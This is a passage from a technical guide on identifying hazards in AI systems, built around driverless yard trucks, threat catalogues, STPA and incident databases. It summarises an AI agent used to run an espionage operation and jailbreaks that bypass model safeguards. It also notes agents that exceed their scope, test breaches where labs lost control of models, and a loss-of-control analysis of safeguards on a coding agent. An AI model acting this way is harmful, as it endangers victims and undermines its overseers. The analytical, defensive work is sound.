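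|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | Fewer than 1 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 100 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 780 | 15 |

If *p* is the chance of a detection in one frame, the chance *Q* of having no four detections in a row after *n* frames is *Q*(*n*) = *Q*(*n* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*p*⁴*Q*(*n* − 5), where *Q* is 1 for up to three frames and 1 − *p*⁴ for four. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces detections by a third, but the chance that any given four frames all contain one drops from 66% to 13%. Because the tracker needs four detections in a row, it then misses far more pedestrians.

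If the trucks approached people 50 times per shift, they would fail to detect a person about four times. Some of those people would step aside, and a separate lidar stop or the bumper switch might protect others. The supervisor's workload would fall from 200 stops to about 91, and the manager would probably consider the change a success. Recorded stops for people would fall from 50 to 46, well within normal variation between shifts. Over 20 shifts, the total would be about 920 instead of 1,000, a large enough difference to raise suspicion if anyone compared the two.

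If frames were fully correlated, the trucks would miss 10% of people at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.8. The engineers should therefore test each threshold by driving a truck at a dummy before they rely on the table.

The safe threshold also depends on the tracker. If the tracker accepted a person after two detections in a row, the independent-frame calculation would give fewer than one missed pedestrian in 100,000 approaches even at a threshold of 0.8, though some of the needless stops would return. An engineer who changes either setting should therefore retest both. Before raising the threshold, the engineers could look for objects that cause the false alarms, such as striped tarpaulins, and move them.

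### AI hazards and ordinary software hazards

People disagree about how to classify such failures. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of supplier management, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be a problem of model capability. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is not an official OECD view, attributes the breaches to a malfunction of the AI systems. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations unacceptable "when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal standards on testing and containment.

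Wrong settings can reasonably be treated as ordinary software hazards. Network teams already know how to find an open database, and change control, in which a second person reviews each change, would help with every setting in the depot's list. But some of these failures depend on what the model does. A conventional test program with an unneeded internet connection would probably never use it, while an agent stuck on a task may look for one. Agents can also exceed their scope when every setting is correct. A conventional check on the threshold would accept 0.8 because it is between 0 and 1.

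The classification determines who checks the settings. If the depot leaves them to its IT staff, they will probably find an exposed fleet server but have no reason to question the threshold. Machine-learning engineers might test the threshold on stored footage but never scan the network, and neither group would necessarily know the truck's stopping distance. The depot can avoid arguing over classification by assigning two named people to each setting, one who controls it and one who knows how a wrong value could harm someone in the yard. For the threshold, these would be a software engineer and a safety engineer, and neither should be able to change it alone.

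## Harmful uses of a system that works as designed

People can use a truck in harmful ways even when its settings are right, its detector and other components work well, and no intruder is on its network. An employee could search the truck's stored video to learn when a former partner leaves work. A worker could ride on the rear step to avoid walking and fall off when the truck brakes.

An attack makes a system do something its operator did not intend. In misuse, the system works as designed, but someone uses the result for a harmful purpose or relies on it for something it cannot do. A patch that restores correct behaviour therefore doesn't prevent misuse. Attack and misuse can occur together, for example if a thief steals a supervisor's password to a video system and then watches the footage. An employee who already has a password can misuse the footage without an attack.

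### Foreseeable misuse in safety standards

Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition doesn't mention the user's intent, so it clearly covers careless users and can also cover malicious ones whose behaviour is predictable. Under the guide, designers should first change the product, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because users might not follow them.

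Other standards treat intent differently. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a terminology entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS, includes a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers hazards from vehicle functions that are limited but not broken, is narrower. It counts overconfidence in a system as a source of misuse but excludes deliberate alterations and any use intended to cause harm. It leaves attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Both standards could therefore miss someone who uses a working function to harm a person without exploiting a vulnerability. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 has to add malicious use separately. From here on, "misuse" covers both intentional and unintentional misuse.

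### Drivers who treat assistance as self-driving

ISO 21448 divides careless misuse by its effect. In direct misuse, the user's action helps cause the dangerous behaviour, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car fails to stop at a stop sign. In indirect misuse, the car would have behaved the same way anyway, but the user makes the outcome worse. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while using a system that needs constant supervision.

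A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, suggests that many drivers are inclined to such misuse. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers regular users of three systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. It reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. The figures are four years old, and the systems and their users may have changed.

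An engineer who assumes an attentive driver can seriously underrate a hazard. Suppose a system sometimes steers towards the next lane, and the engineer rates the hazard S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability. These add up to 8, which gives level B. But the guidance in ISO 26262 assigns C3 when fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. If more than one driver in ten is too distracted to react, the sum rises to 10 and the level to D. The survey doesn't show how many drivers are distracted at any given moment, because a driver can feel comfortable without looking away.

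Design may influence this behaviour. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Nissan's system stays on when the driver adjusts the steering, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car in its lane. The 2022 results fit this explanation, but Nissan buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers. Manufacturers could predict this behaviour, because in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, some drivers who preferred hands-free steering said it would give them more opportunity to do other things.

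### Impersonation fraud

A voice-cloning service takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new speech in the same voice. A fraudster can use it to call a parent in their child's voice, claiming to have had an accident and to need money. The fraudster needs a recording, a phone number and a plausible story, but doesn't have to break into a computer or craft inputs that make the model fail. The service produces the speech it was designed to produce.

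The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses reported to its internet crime centre in 2025. AARP, a US organisation for older people, says that older adults accounted for $352 million of these losses and that the schemes include cloned voices in "family in distress" calls. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the total is not a measure of voice cloning. The FBI also recorded $798 million in losses from people impersonating government officials, but that figure includes fraud without AI.

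The average loss was about $39,900 for an AI-related complaint and $20,700 for all complaints. Investment scams make up most of the AI-related losses and averaged about $118,500 whether or not they involved AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. Victims may not realise that a voice was artificial, and iTnews reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low. The figures are good evidence that AI-related fraud is common and costly, but not of how much the AI contributed.

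### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A more detailed record of criminal use comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

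| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any method of avoiding a victim's defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude as a programming assistant, which is one of its intended uses. The table doesn't show how often attackers in general use each method. A low share may mean they use it without AI, use another company's model or avoid detection. The 832 accounts include only banned ones for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the methods, so brief or well-disguised misuse is probably under-represented.

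Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that ATT&CK "does not fully capture" what makes attackers who use AI dangerous. Its main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers had the coding agent Claude Code carry out much of the operation, including exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing credentials and making tactical decisions, with human input at only a few points. They used 30 ATT&CK techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, but received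 the maximum risk score of 100. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for an agent that links them.

All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK entry, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the researchers were extracting methods in order to match them to ATT&CK. The argument for a gap depends more on the espionage case and on Anthropic's own scoring, which make the gap plausible but not well measured. The missing behaviour would matter to an organisation under attack, because an agent could move to its next step before anyone had responded to the last one.

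### What catalogues include

In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker enables misuse of generative AI by getting around the system owner's technical restrictions, for example to obtain harmful text that the model would normally refuse to write. ATLAS has a comparable entry on jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards.

ATLAS also includes entries in which AI is the attacker's tool. They cover obtaining generative AI, using deepfakes for phishing or to pass identity checks, and buying resold access to AI services. An engineer who builds a voice-cloning service could learn a good deal from them about how criminals might use it. But they describe an adversary's steps towards a target, so they don't prompt the engineer to ask who might want each of a product's capabilities. They also leave out the inattentive driver, who has no adversarial goal.

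Entries about defeating safeguards are also limited to cases where a safeguard exists. A red team working from the jailbreak entry tries to make the model do something it refuses to do, so the team has no reason to examine requests the model already fulfils. One such request might be for the sentence "Mum, it's me, I've had an accident", which an actor might need for a radio play. The sentence becomes harmful only when someone uses it in a fraudulent phone call, which the service has no way to monitor.

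As an illustration, suppose fraudsters send a voice service 1,000 requests in a month. Two hundred contain an obvious sign of fraud, such as a false claim to be a tax inspector, and the service's filter blocks 95% of these. The other 800 look ordinary, and the filter passes them all. The filter would score 95% on a test of obvious requests but stop only 19% of the fraud. A better jailbreak defence could raise that to 20% at most. The service could stop more fraud by requiring the owner of each voice to read out a random sentence before the voice is cloned.

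People who discover harmful uses of an AI system may have no way to report them to its vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that AI vendors' disclosure policies rarely accept reports of jailbreaks or harmful output.

### Camera footage at the depot

To find misuse that catalogues don't suggest, an engineer can start from what the system makes possible, including things nobody bought it for. For each capability, the engineer asks who could want it, who would be harmed, and whether the system's records or a likely complaint would tell the operator about the harm. If neither would, the operator can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign of safety.

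The list of people who could want a capability should begin with those who already have access to it. For the trucks' cameras, the list might look like this.

| What the footage makes possible | Who could want it | Who would be harmed | Outside the operator's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one worker's movements over several weeks | An employee looking for a former partner | The former partner | Yes, if the harm happens away from the depot |
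| Timing people's breaks | A manager under pressure to cut costs | Yard workers | Partly, since workers may not know about it |
| Seeing when loaded trailers stand unattended | An employee who sells information to thieves | Hauliers and owners of the goods | No, but the theft may not lead back to the footage |
| Watching the street beyond the fence | A bored employee | Neighbours and passers-by | Yes |
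| Checking whether a part of the yard is empty | A mechanic about to start a machine | Anyone the cameras do not cover | No, but the operator finds out only after an injury |

The mechanic in the last row means no harm. The detector is supposed to find people in front of a truck, and it may do so perfectly while somebody kneels behind a trailer, outside the view of any truck's detector. If the mechanic searches the latest detections, finds none in that part of the yard and starts the machine, that person may be injured even though the detector worked. The operator could prevent this by requiring the mechanic to lock the area and walk through it first, and by not offering a screen that labels parts of the yard "empty".

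The first row depends on how long the operator keeps the video. Suppose the trucks film a worker 30 times in an eight-hour shift. If the operator keeps all the video for the three months between retrainings, and the worker has 60 shifts in that time, the archive will contain 1,800 sightings of the worker, each with a time and place. That is enough to show when the worker arrives, which gate they use and whom they meet. Deleting video after five shifts would reduce the number of sightings to 150.

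Several measures against other hazards make this one worse. The depot keeps video of stops so that engineers can look for attacks, and snow footage for retraining. It should store selected clips and a random sample for those purposes and delete the rest. It could also blur faces in the stored copies if a test shows that the retrained detector still finds people at least as well.

Access logs would offer limited protection because the supervisor has a legitimate reason to open video about 200 times a shift, so a few harmful searches would be hard to notice. But the supervisor needs only live video from a stopped truck to restart it. If the screen showed nothing else, any search of the archive would be unusual enough for someone to check. Limiting the screen this way follows the order in ISO/IEC's guide by changing the design before relying on a rule that tells staff not to look.

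### Which misuses to include

One objection is that people can misuse anything. A thief can use a ladder, but nobody expects its manufacturer to prevent burglary. An analysis that listed every conceivable misuse would be endless, and readers would probably miss the serious entries.

Standards deal with this by drawing a boundary, but boundaries based on intent or fault don't suit every system. An article on medical devices by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, describes a separate category of "abnormal use", such as sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information. A manufacturer often has little control over such behaviour after selling a device. The operator of an online service or a camera archive has far more, because it can limit what each user sees, watch for patterns and close accounts, as Anthropic did. Excluding deliberate harm would mean ignoring misuse that the operator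 is well placed to stop.

A better rule is to include a misuse if someone with realistic access could predictably attempt it, and if the system makes the harm easier, greater or harder to detect than it would be without any system of that kind. Evidence that people have misused similar systems in the same way is enough to show that an attempt is predictable, but it isn't required. If the comparison were only with the absence of one supplier's system, every supplier could point out that criminals can get the same help from a competitor, and nobody would analyse the misuse.

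The rule includes voice cloning, because few fraudsters could imitate a stranger's child unaided. It also includes texting while driving, because although people text in ordinary cars too, the IIHS respondents said they were more likely to do such things with the assistance on. At the depot, it includes the search for a former partner and the worker on the rear step. It excludes an employee who uses the footage to learn where the walkways are, since anyone in the yard can see them. It includes a thief who uses the footage to learn when trailers are usually unattended, because three months of video would show this, while a look through the fence would show only whether a trailer is unattended now.

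Once a misuse is in the analysis, the engineers shouldn't rank it by multiplying scores for intent, capability and harm, because the mechanic has no harmful intent and the product would be zero. Guru and colleagues instead add the parts of their score, so that an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working exploit still gets attention. The sum is not a probability, though, and the depot would still have to prioritize misuse that could injure someone.

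The engineers should also record each misuse they exclude and why, because one that makes little difference now could become a serious hazard if the system changes. For example, if the operator later adds face recognition to the archive, finding one person's movements would take seconds instead of days of watching video.

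## Combining catalogues, incident records and system analysis

An operator who wants to cover attacks, accidents and misuse together needs several sources of hazards, and the order in which engineers consult them can affect what they find. System analysis, with a method such as STPA, should usually come before the threat catalogue. The depot's engineers could work in this order:

1. Define the losses and the operating limits. The limits are the conditions in which the trucks may drive, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance at which the detector must register a dummy.
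2. Analyse the system with STPA. The control diagram includes the people who are easy to forget, such as the gate guard and the labelling contractor.
3. Add failure taxonomies. For each model, the engineers go through the kinds of failure that need no attacker and add any cause that the diagram did not suggest.
4. Search incident records. They look for accidents with similar vehicles, sites and tasks, with or without AI, and check whether the analysis already contains each cause.
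5. Challenge the result with the threat catalogue. For every technique, they point to a scenario that covers it, add a new scenario, or write down why the technique cannot apply.

Khlaaf recommends defining operating limits, as in the first step. Automated-vehicle engineers call these limits an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Without these limits, nobody can say whether driving in snow is a hazard to control or a use the depot forbids. Khlaaf also supports putting the catalogue inside the wider analysis, because a threat can count as one kind of hazard.

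After the last step, the engineers will often need to return to the second. If they notice from an ATLAS entry on tampered model files that the diagram omits the server that distributes the weights, they should add the server and examine its control actions too.

### Starting from the catalogue

Starting from the catalogue is faster. For example, one engineer might answer every relevant ATLAS entry in three days, while a team of three might need two weeks for the control diagram and its scenarios. The engineer would also finish with attacks concrete enough to test. If the trucks are already running and the fleet server might be open to the internet, the depot should look for such weaknesses at once.

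The main drawback is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first ideas one meets. A team that spends its first meeting on evasion and prompt injection may draw a diagram centred on the detector and the dispatch assistant and leave out the guard. This is plausible, but the experiments described below compare methods, not the order in which one team uses them, so they do not show how much anchoring would harm the analysis.

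The depot can avoid most of the conflict by having two people start at the same time. One goes through the catalogue while the other leads the system analysis, and neither sees the other's list until both have finished. The engineers get testable attacks early, without those attacks shaping the diagram. The depot can also use the two independent lists to estimate how many scenarios both people missed.

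### A controlled comparison of three methods

Direct comparisons of hazard-identification methods are rare. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and work out the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event and trace the combinations of causes that could produce it.

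Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote, sorted them by type and recorded the time taken.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Mean time |
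|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they produced only about 10% more per minute. Each session had a two-hour limit, and the STPA groups used an average of 116 minutes, so some may have run out of time. A full analysis could take much longer.

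Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of everything findable that a method finds. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The column therefore shows each method's share of the total, but not how much a team would miss by using one method alone.

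The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each group handed in one joint report per session, giving only three reports per method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, none of the systems contained a learned model, and nobody used a threat catalogue. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners find more kinds of problem in software, but it can't show how STPA compares with ATLAS.

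Khlaaf gives another reason not to rely on FMEA and fault trees for AI. Both come from hardware engineering, where parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, because a design error causes a failure whenever the conditions that expose it recur. Reviewing a model's design helps less than reviewing the design of ordinary software, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If the detector used at the depot has learned to miss crouching people, it misses them from all 50 trucks, whereas a worn valve affects the brakes of only one.

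This is a good argument against using a measured failure rate as proof that a detector is safe, but a weaker one against listing failures component by component, because the students who used FMEA found nearly as many types of requirement as those who used STPA. The depot should keep FMEA for the brakes and the bumper switch as part of a wider analysis, which is where Khlaaf also thinks it belongs.

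### Trials on systems that contain AI

Published trials of system analysis on AI are mostly worked examples, which show that a method can be used but not that it finds more hazards than another. In their trail-recommendation example, Hong and colleagues began with 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses, and derived 145 losses. These led to 1,159 suggested hazards, which they merged into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. They had no second team brainstorming without STPA, so it is unclear how much of this came from STPA and how much from thinking about the app for longer.

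In this example, generating the hazards took little effort, but designing countermeasures for all of them would take much more. Hong and colleagues did so for only three of the 50. With a language model's help, they found 10 to 15 possible designs per hazard, which would mean 500 to 750 designs for the full list. If an engineer took five minutes to judge each one, the work would take 42 to 63 hours. Hong and colleagues describe ordinary STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on expertise that most software developers lack.

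Other researchers have adapted STPA to learned models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers control actions during a model's development. With DeepSTPA, the researchers found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but the analysis took longer and was more complex. They were testing their own method, so an independent trial might find a smaller advantage. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps for systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the rules of control are inside a trained network. The depot can include model development in its analysis with little extra work by drawing the labelling contractor and the quarterly retraining as parts of the control structure.

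The most ambitious recent trial concerns companies that develop the most advanced models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many of these companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, which can obscure risks from its configuration, its access and its connections to other systems. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such risks in an imaginary company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents and applied three methods:

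- STECA, a relative of STPA for early designs, looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback in a written description. It produced about 50 findings. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting the AI, had no named person or team to carry them out. One controller could expand the AI's deployment, but none had the stated power to reduce it.
- STPA showed that a correct intervention can fail because monitoring or action comes too late.
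- FRAM, which examines how everyday variations in work combine, showed how safeguards can gradually lose their independence and stop matching what the AI can do.

The findings differ enough to suggest that a single method would have missed some of them. But Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may cover things its public documents omit, and they had no operating data to check whether the predicted problems occur. Their questions are still useful elsewhere. The depot has a rule for suspending driverless operation in snow, so its engineers should ask who can impose the suspension, who can lift it, and whether it is easier to lift than to impose.

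All these methods depend on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which let others inspect the analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for them. A record should therefore name the analysts and explain where they drew the system's boundary. If two people at the depot analyse the same control action separately and only half of their scenarios match, one person's list is not enough.

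### What incident records add

A catalogue contains attacks that somebody considered worth listing, whereas general incident records also contain accidents and misuse that nobody planned as a demonstration. Incident records can correct an analysis that looks complete, although they and catalogues each have their own bias.

| Record | What it adds | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Harms and near misses of many kinds, with or without an attacker | Journalists' choice of stories, with few technical details |
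| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Recent news events, including some that could have caused harm but did not | Automatic sorting, and reliance on the first days of coverage |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in AI systems, which may not have hurt anyone yet | Probably favours systems that outsiders can test |
| Accident investigations in a particular sector | Detailed technical and organisational causes | Investigators concentrate on serious accidents in regulated settings |

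In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), AIID's editors explain that its entries are hard to count. Several crashes of the same car model may have separate entries with no technical detail to tell them apart, while a disinformation campaign that harmed people many times may have only one entry. Volunteers and researchers have added classifications, including a failure taxonomy that links a system's purpose and method to the probable technical cause and marks how certain that cause is. In 2024 the failure taxonomy covered 188 of more than 750 incidents, so an engineer who filtered by failure type would have missed about three-quarters of the database.

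In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports. They accept the criticism that news reports seldom contain enough detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. The database now tags official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received one since tagging began.

Richards and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish detailed findings. Safety investigators did publish their evidence on the Tempe crash, so the researcher Carl Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk in that one accident, including organisational and cultural ones. The depot's engineers will learn more from reading two or three such investigations in full than from skimming hundreds of news summaries.

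Analysts should also search workplace accident records for ordinary lorries, which a search for "AI" would exclude. Reversing vehicles hit people long before pedestrian detectors existed, and records of these accidents can show where people stand, why they step behind a trailer and what they fail to hear.

### Changes in news coverage

The OECD monitor collects incidents automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Language models also write each event's summary and details from the three highest-ranked articles. The OECD says the monitor covers only a subset of the world's incidents.

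The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later articles are likely to end up under a separate event. An official investigation usually takes months, so its findings may never appear beside the original report. The monitor's page gives two detection rates, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still reprocessing older entries, so a jump in the counts around that date is not good evidence that incidents or hazards became more common.

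Language probably also affects which accidents are recorded. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the news service takes in more than 150,000 English articles a day. An accident reported only in a local Polish newspaper could easily be absent.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage grew for some themes, shrank for others, and rose and fell for the rest. A theme's share can move in the opposite direction from its number of reports. For example, if robots accounted for 20 of 200 reports one year and 40 of 1,000 a few years later, their share would have fallen from 10% to 4% even though the number of reports about them had doubled.

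The trend most relevant to the depot is a significant fall in coverage of robots after 2018, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found by grouping AIID reports by subject in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. Coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. They think journalists turned to systems that affect more people, and they attribute a drop in reports in 2022 to the database's own data collection. The three students' analysis has not been peer-reviewed, but it shows why a shortage of recent reports of robot incidents would be poor evidence that industrial vehicles have become safer.

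More recently, TIME reported that incidents involving malicious use of AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users or more press interest, and the reports alone cannot separate these explanations. An engineer who relied on these figures to shift effort from accidents to attacks could therefore be misled.

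To measure the bias, researchers would need a second count that does not depend on news, such as compulsory crash reports for the same vehicles and period. Until they have one for a particular kind of system, they can use incident databases to find causes but not to estimate frequencies. The same caution applies to ATLAS case studies, because reports of attacks are also filtered before they become case studies.

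### Cisco's combined framework

Some broader taxonomies are meant to replace several lists with one. In December 2025, the network-equipment company Cisco published an example, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content, and covers the whole life of a model, from data collection to incident response.

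The depot could use some of the objectives as prompts. "Communication Compromise", for example, includes impersonating users or system components and tampering with an agent's calls to its tools. That should lead an engineer to examine the messages between the dispatch assistant and the fleet server.

Cisco's comparison with other catalogues is less helpful. Cisco rates each catalogue on seven dimensions, giving its own framework a "Yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "No" on four. One of the four is coverage of multiple agents and tools, although ATLAS already had an entry on changing an agent's configuration in September 2025. Another is coverage of different types of data, although ATLAS has case studies on face recognition. An engineer choosing between the catalogues should compare their entries directly.

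The word "safety" in the framework's title could also mislead someone who works on machinery. Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping to ensure ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values. The safety part of their taxonomy lists harmful content that people enter or AI systems generate, so it does not cover a late brake command. The technical part starts from an attacker's objectives, so it does not cover hazards that involve no attacker, such as snow. Using Cisco's framework in the last step of the working order may reveal more attacks than using ATLAS alone, but it would not replace the system analysis.

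### Estimating how many scenarios remain

Suppose the engineers have finished both searches at the depot. They found 18 loss scenarios using the catalogue and 40 using the system analysis (all the depot's numbers are illustrative). Both searches found 12 of the same scenarios, so the engineers know of 18 + 40 − 12 = 46. They can use the overlap to estimate how many scenarios both searches missed.

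The calculation is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Software teams have adapted it for inspections. Two reviewers read the same program separately and list the defects they find. If the lists mostly match, few defects probably remain unfound, but if they barely overlap, there are probably many that neither reviewer found.

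At the depot, the catalogue search found 12 of the 40 scenarios from the system analysis, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all scenarios, then its 18 are 30% of the total, and the total is 60. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of shared entries. Here 18 × 40 / 12 = 60, which suggests that 14 scenarios remain unfound.

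Because the lists are so short, this figure has a 95% range of about 51 to 83 from chance alone, according to a standard approximation. It also depends on which scenarios count as the same. One engineer might match "a patterned jacket hides a person" with "the detector misses a person", while another might count them separately.

| Scenarios in common | Known scenarios | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
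|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 | 80 | 31 |
| 12 | 46 | 60 | 14 |
| 15 | 43 | 48 | 5 |

The engineers should therefore agree on the level of detail before they compare the lists, and ask someone who wrote neither list to do the matching.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent searches. If some scenarios are easy for both searches to find, the overlap is larger than it should be and the estimate is too low. The engineers can check for this by dividing the scenarios into groups.

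| Group | From the catalogue | From system analysis | In common | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involve the detector | 10 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| Do not involve the detector | 8 | 28 | 4 | 56 | 24 |
| Sum of both groups | 18 | 40 | 12 | 71 | 25 |

The same lists now give an estimate of 71 instead of 60, with 25 unfound instead of 14. Both searches are good at finding problems with the detector, and their agreement there had made it hard to see how much they miss elsewhere. The division also shows the engineers where to look next.

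Grouping cannot correct for scenarios that neither search could find. Suppose that another 20 scenarios involve the gate guard, whom the diagram omits and the catalogue does not mention. They appear on neither list, so they do not change the estimate. The estimate also leaves out attacks that nobody has described yet, which the depot has to estimate separately, using the rate of new attacks and the catalogue's lag. The estimate may instead be too high if the system analysis is best at finding the scenarios that the catalogue search misses, because the overlap is then unusually small.

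The two people must also work separately. If the person with the catalogue has read the system analysis, they may repeat its scenarios or write down only new ones, and either would distort the count. Using the same language model to draft both lists would cause a similar problem, because both would omit the hazards it misses. The depot should therefore treat a high estimate as a reason to continue, but not a low one as proof that the work is finished.

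### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer from outside the team has to judge the search from its record. The reviewer first looks for evidence that the team examined each reason a catalogue omits hazards. For scope gaps, this could be a control diagram and the scenarios that match no catalogue entry. For evidence gaps, it could be an explanation of who would have noticed and reported an attack. For entry lag, it could be the dates of the catalogue file and of the papers and supplier notices the team searched.

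Exclusions need reasons that can later turn out to be false. "Not applicable" gives a reviewer nothing to test.

If a language model helped with the analysis, the reviewer should ask for a log of the model's use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers applied STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool. The hazards they found include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The log should include at least the model version, the instructions and system description the model received, and the names of the people who checked its output.

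The team also needs to choose a stopping rule before the work starts. It could stop when it has an answer for every control action and catalogue entry, and a new analyst working alone finds no further scenario that could injure someone. Finding nothing new is only informative if the analyst searched well, which the team can judge by how many known scenarios the analyst rediscovers. Suppose the analyst finds 12 of the 46, or 26%, and nothing new. If 14 scenarios remained and were as easy to find as the known ones, the chance of missing them all would be 0.74¹⁴, or about 1.5%. Unfound scenarios are probably harder to find than known ones, so the true chance is probably higher. If a deadline ends the search early, the team should record that, and the operator could keep people and trucks apart until the team has finished.

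Finally, the record should list the events that require the team to reopen the analysis. These include a new component, permission or supplier. Changes in people's work matter as much, for example if the depot moves a walkway or hires temporary staff for the winter. The team should also reopen the analysis after any near miss whose cause is not in the record, or when somebody shows that a safeguard no longer works.

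The table shows how a weak record and an adequate one might differ for the same yard trucks.

| Item | Weak record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gaps | "We reviewed all ATLAS techniques" | A control diagram that includes the guard and the contractor, and 28 scenarios with no match in the catalogue list |
| Evidence gaps | "ATLAS has no vehicle cases, so attacks are unlikely" | "ATLAS has no vehicle cases, but the supervisor would log a taped pattern as a sensor fault. Likelihood unknown, severity S3" |
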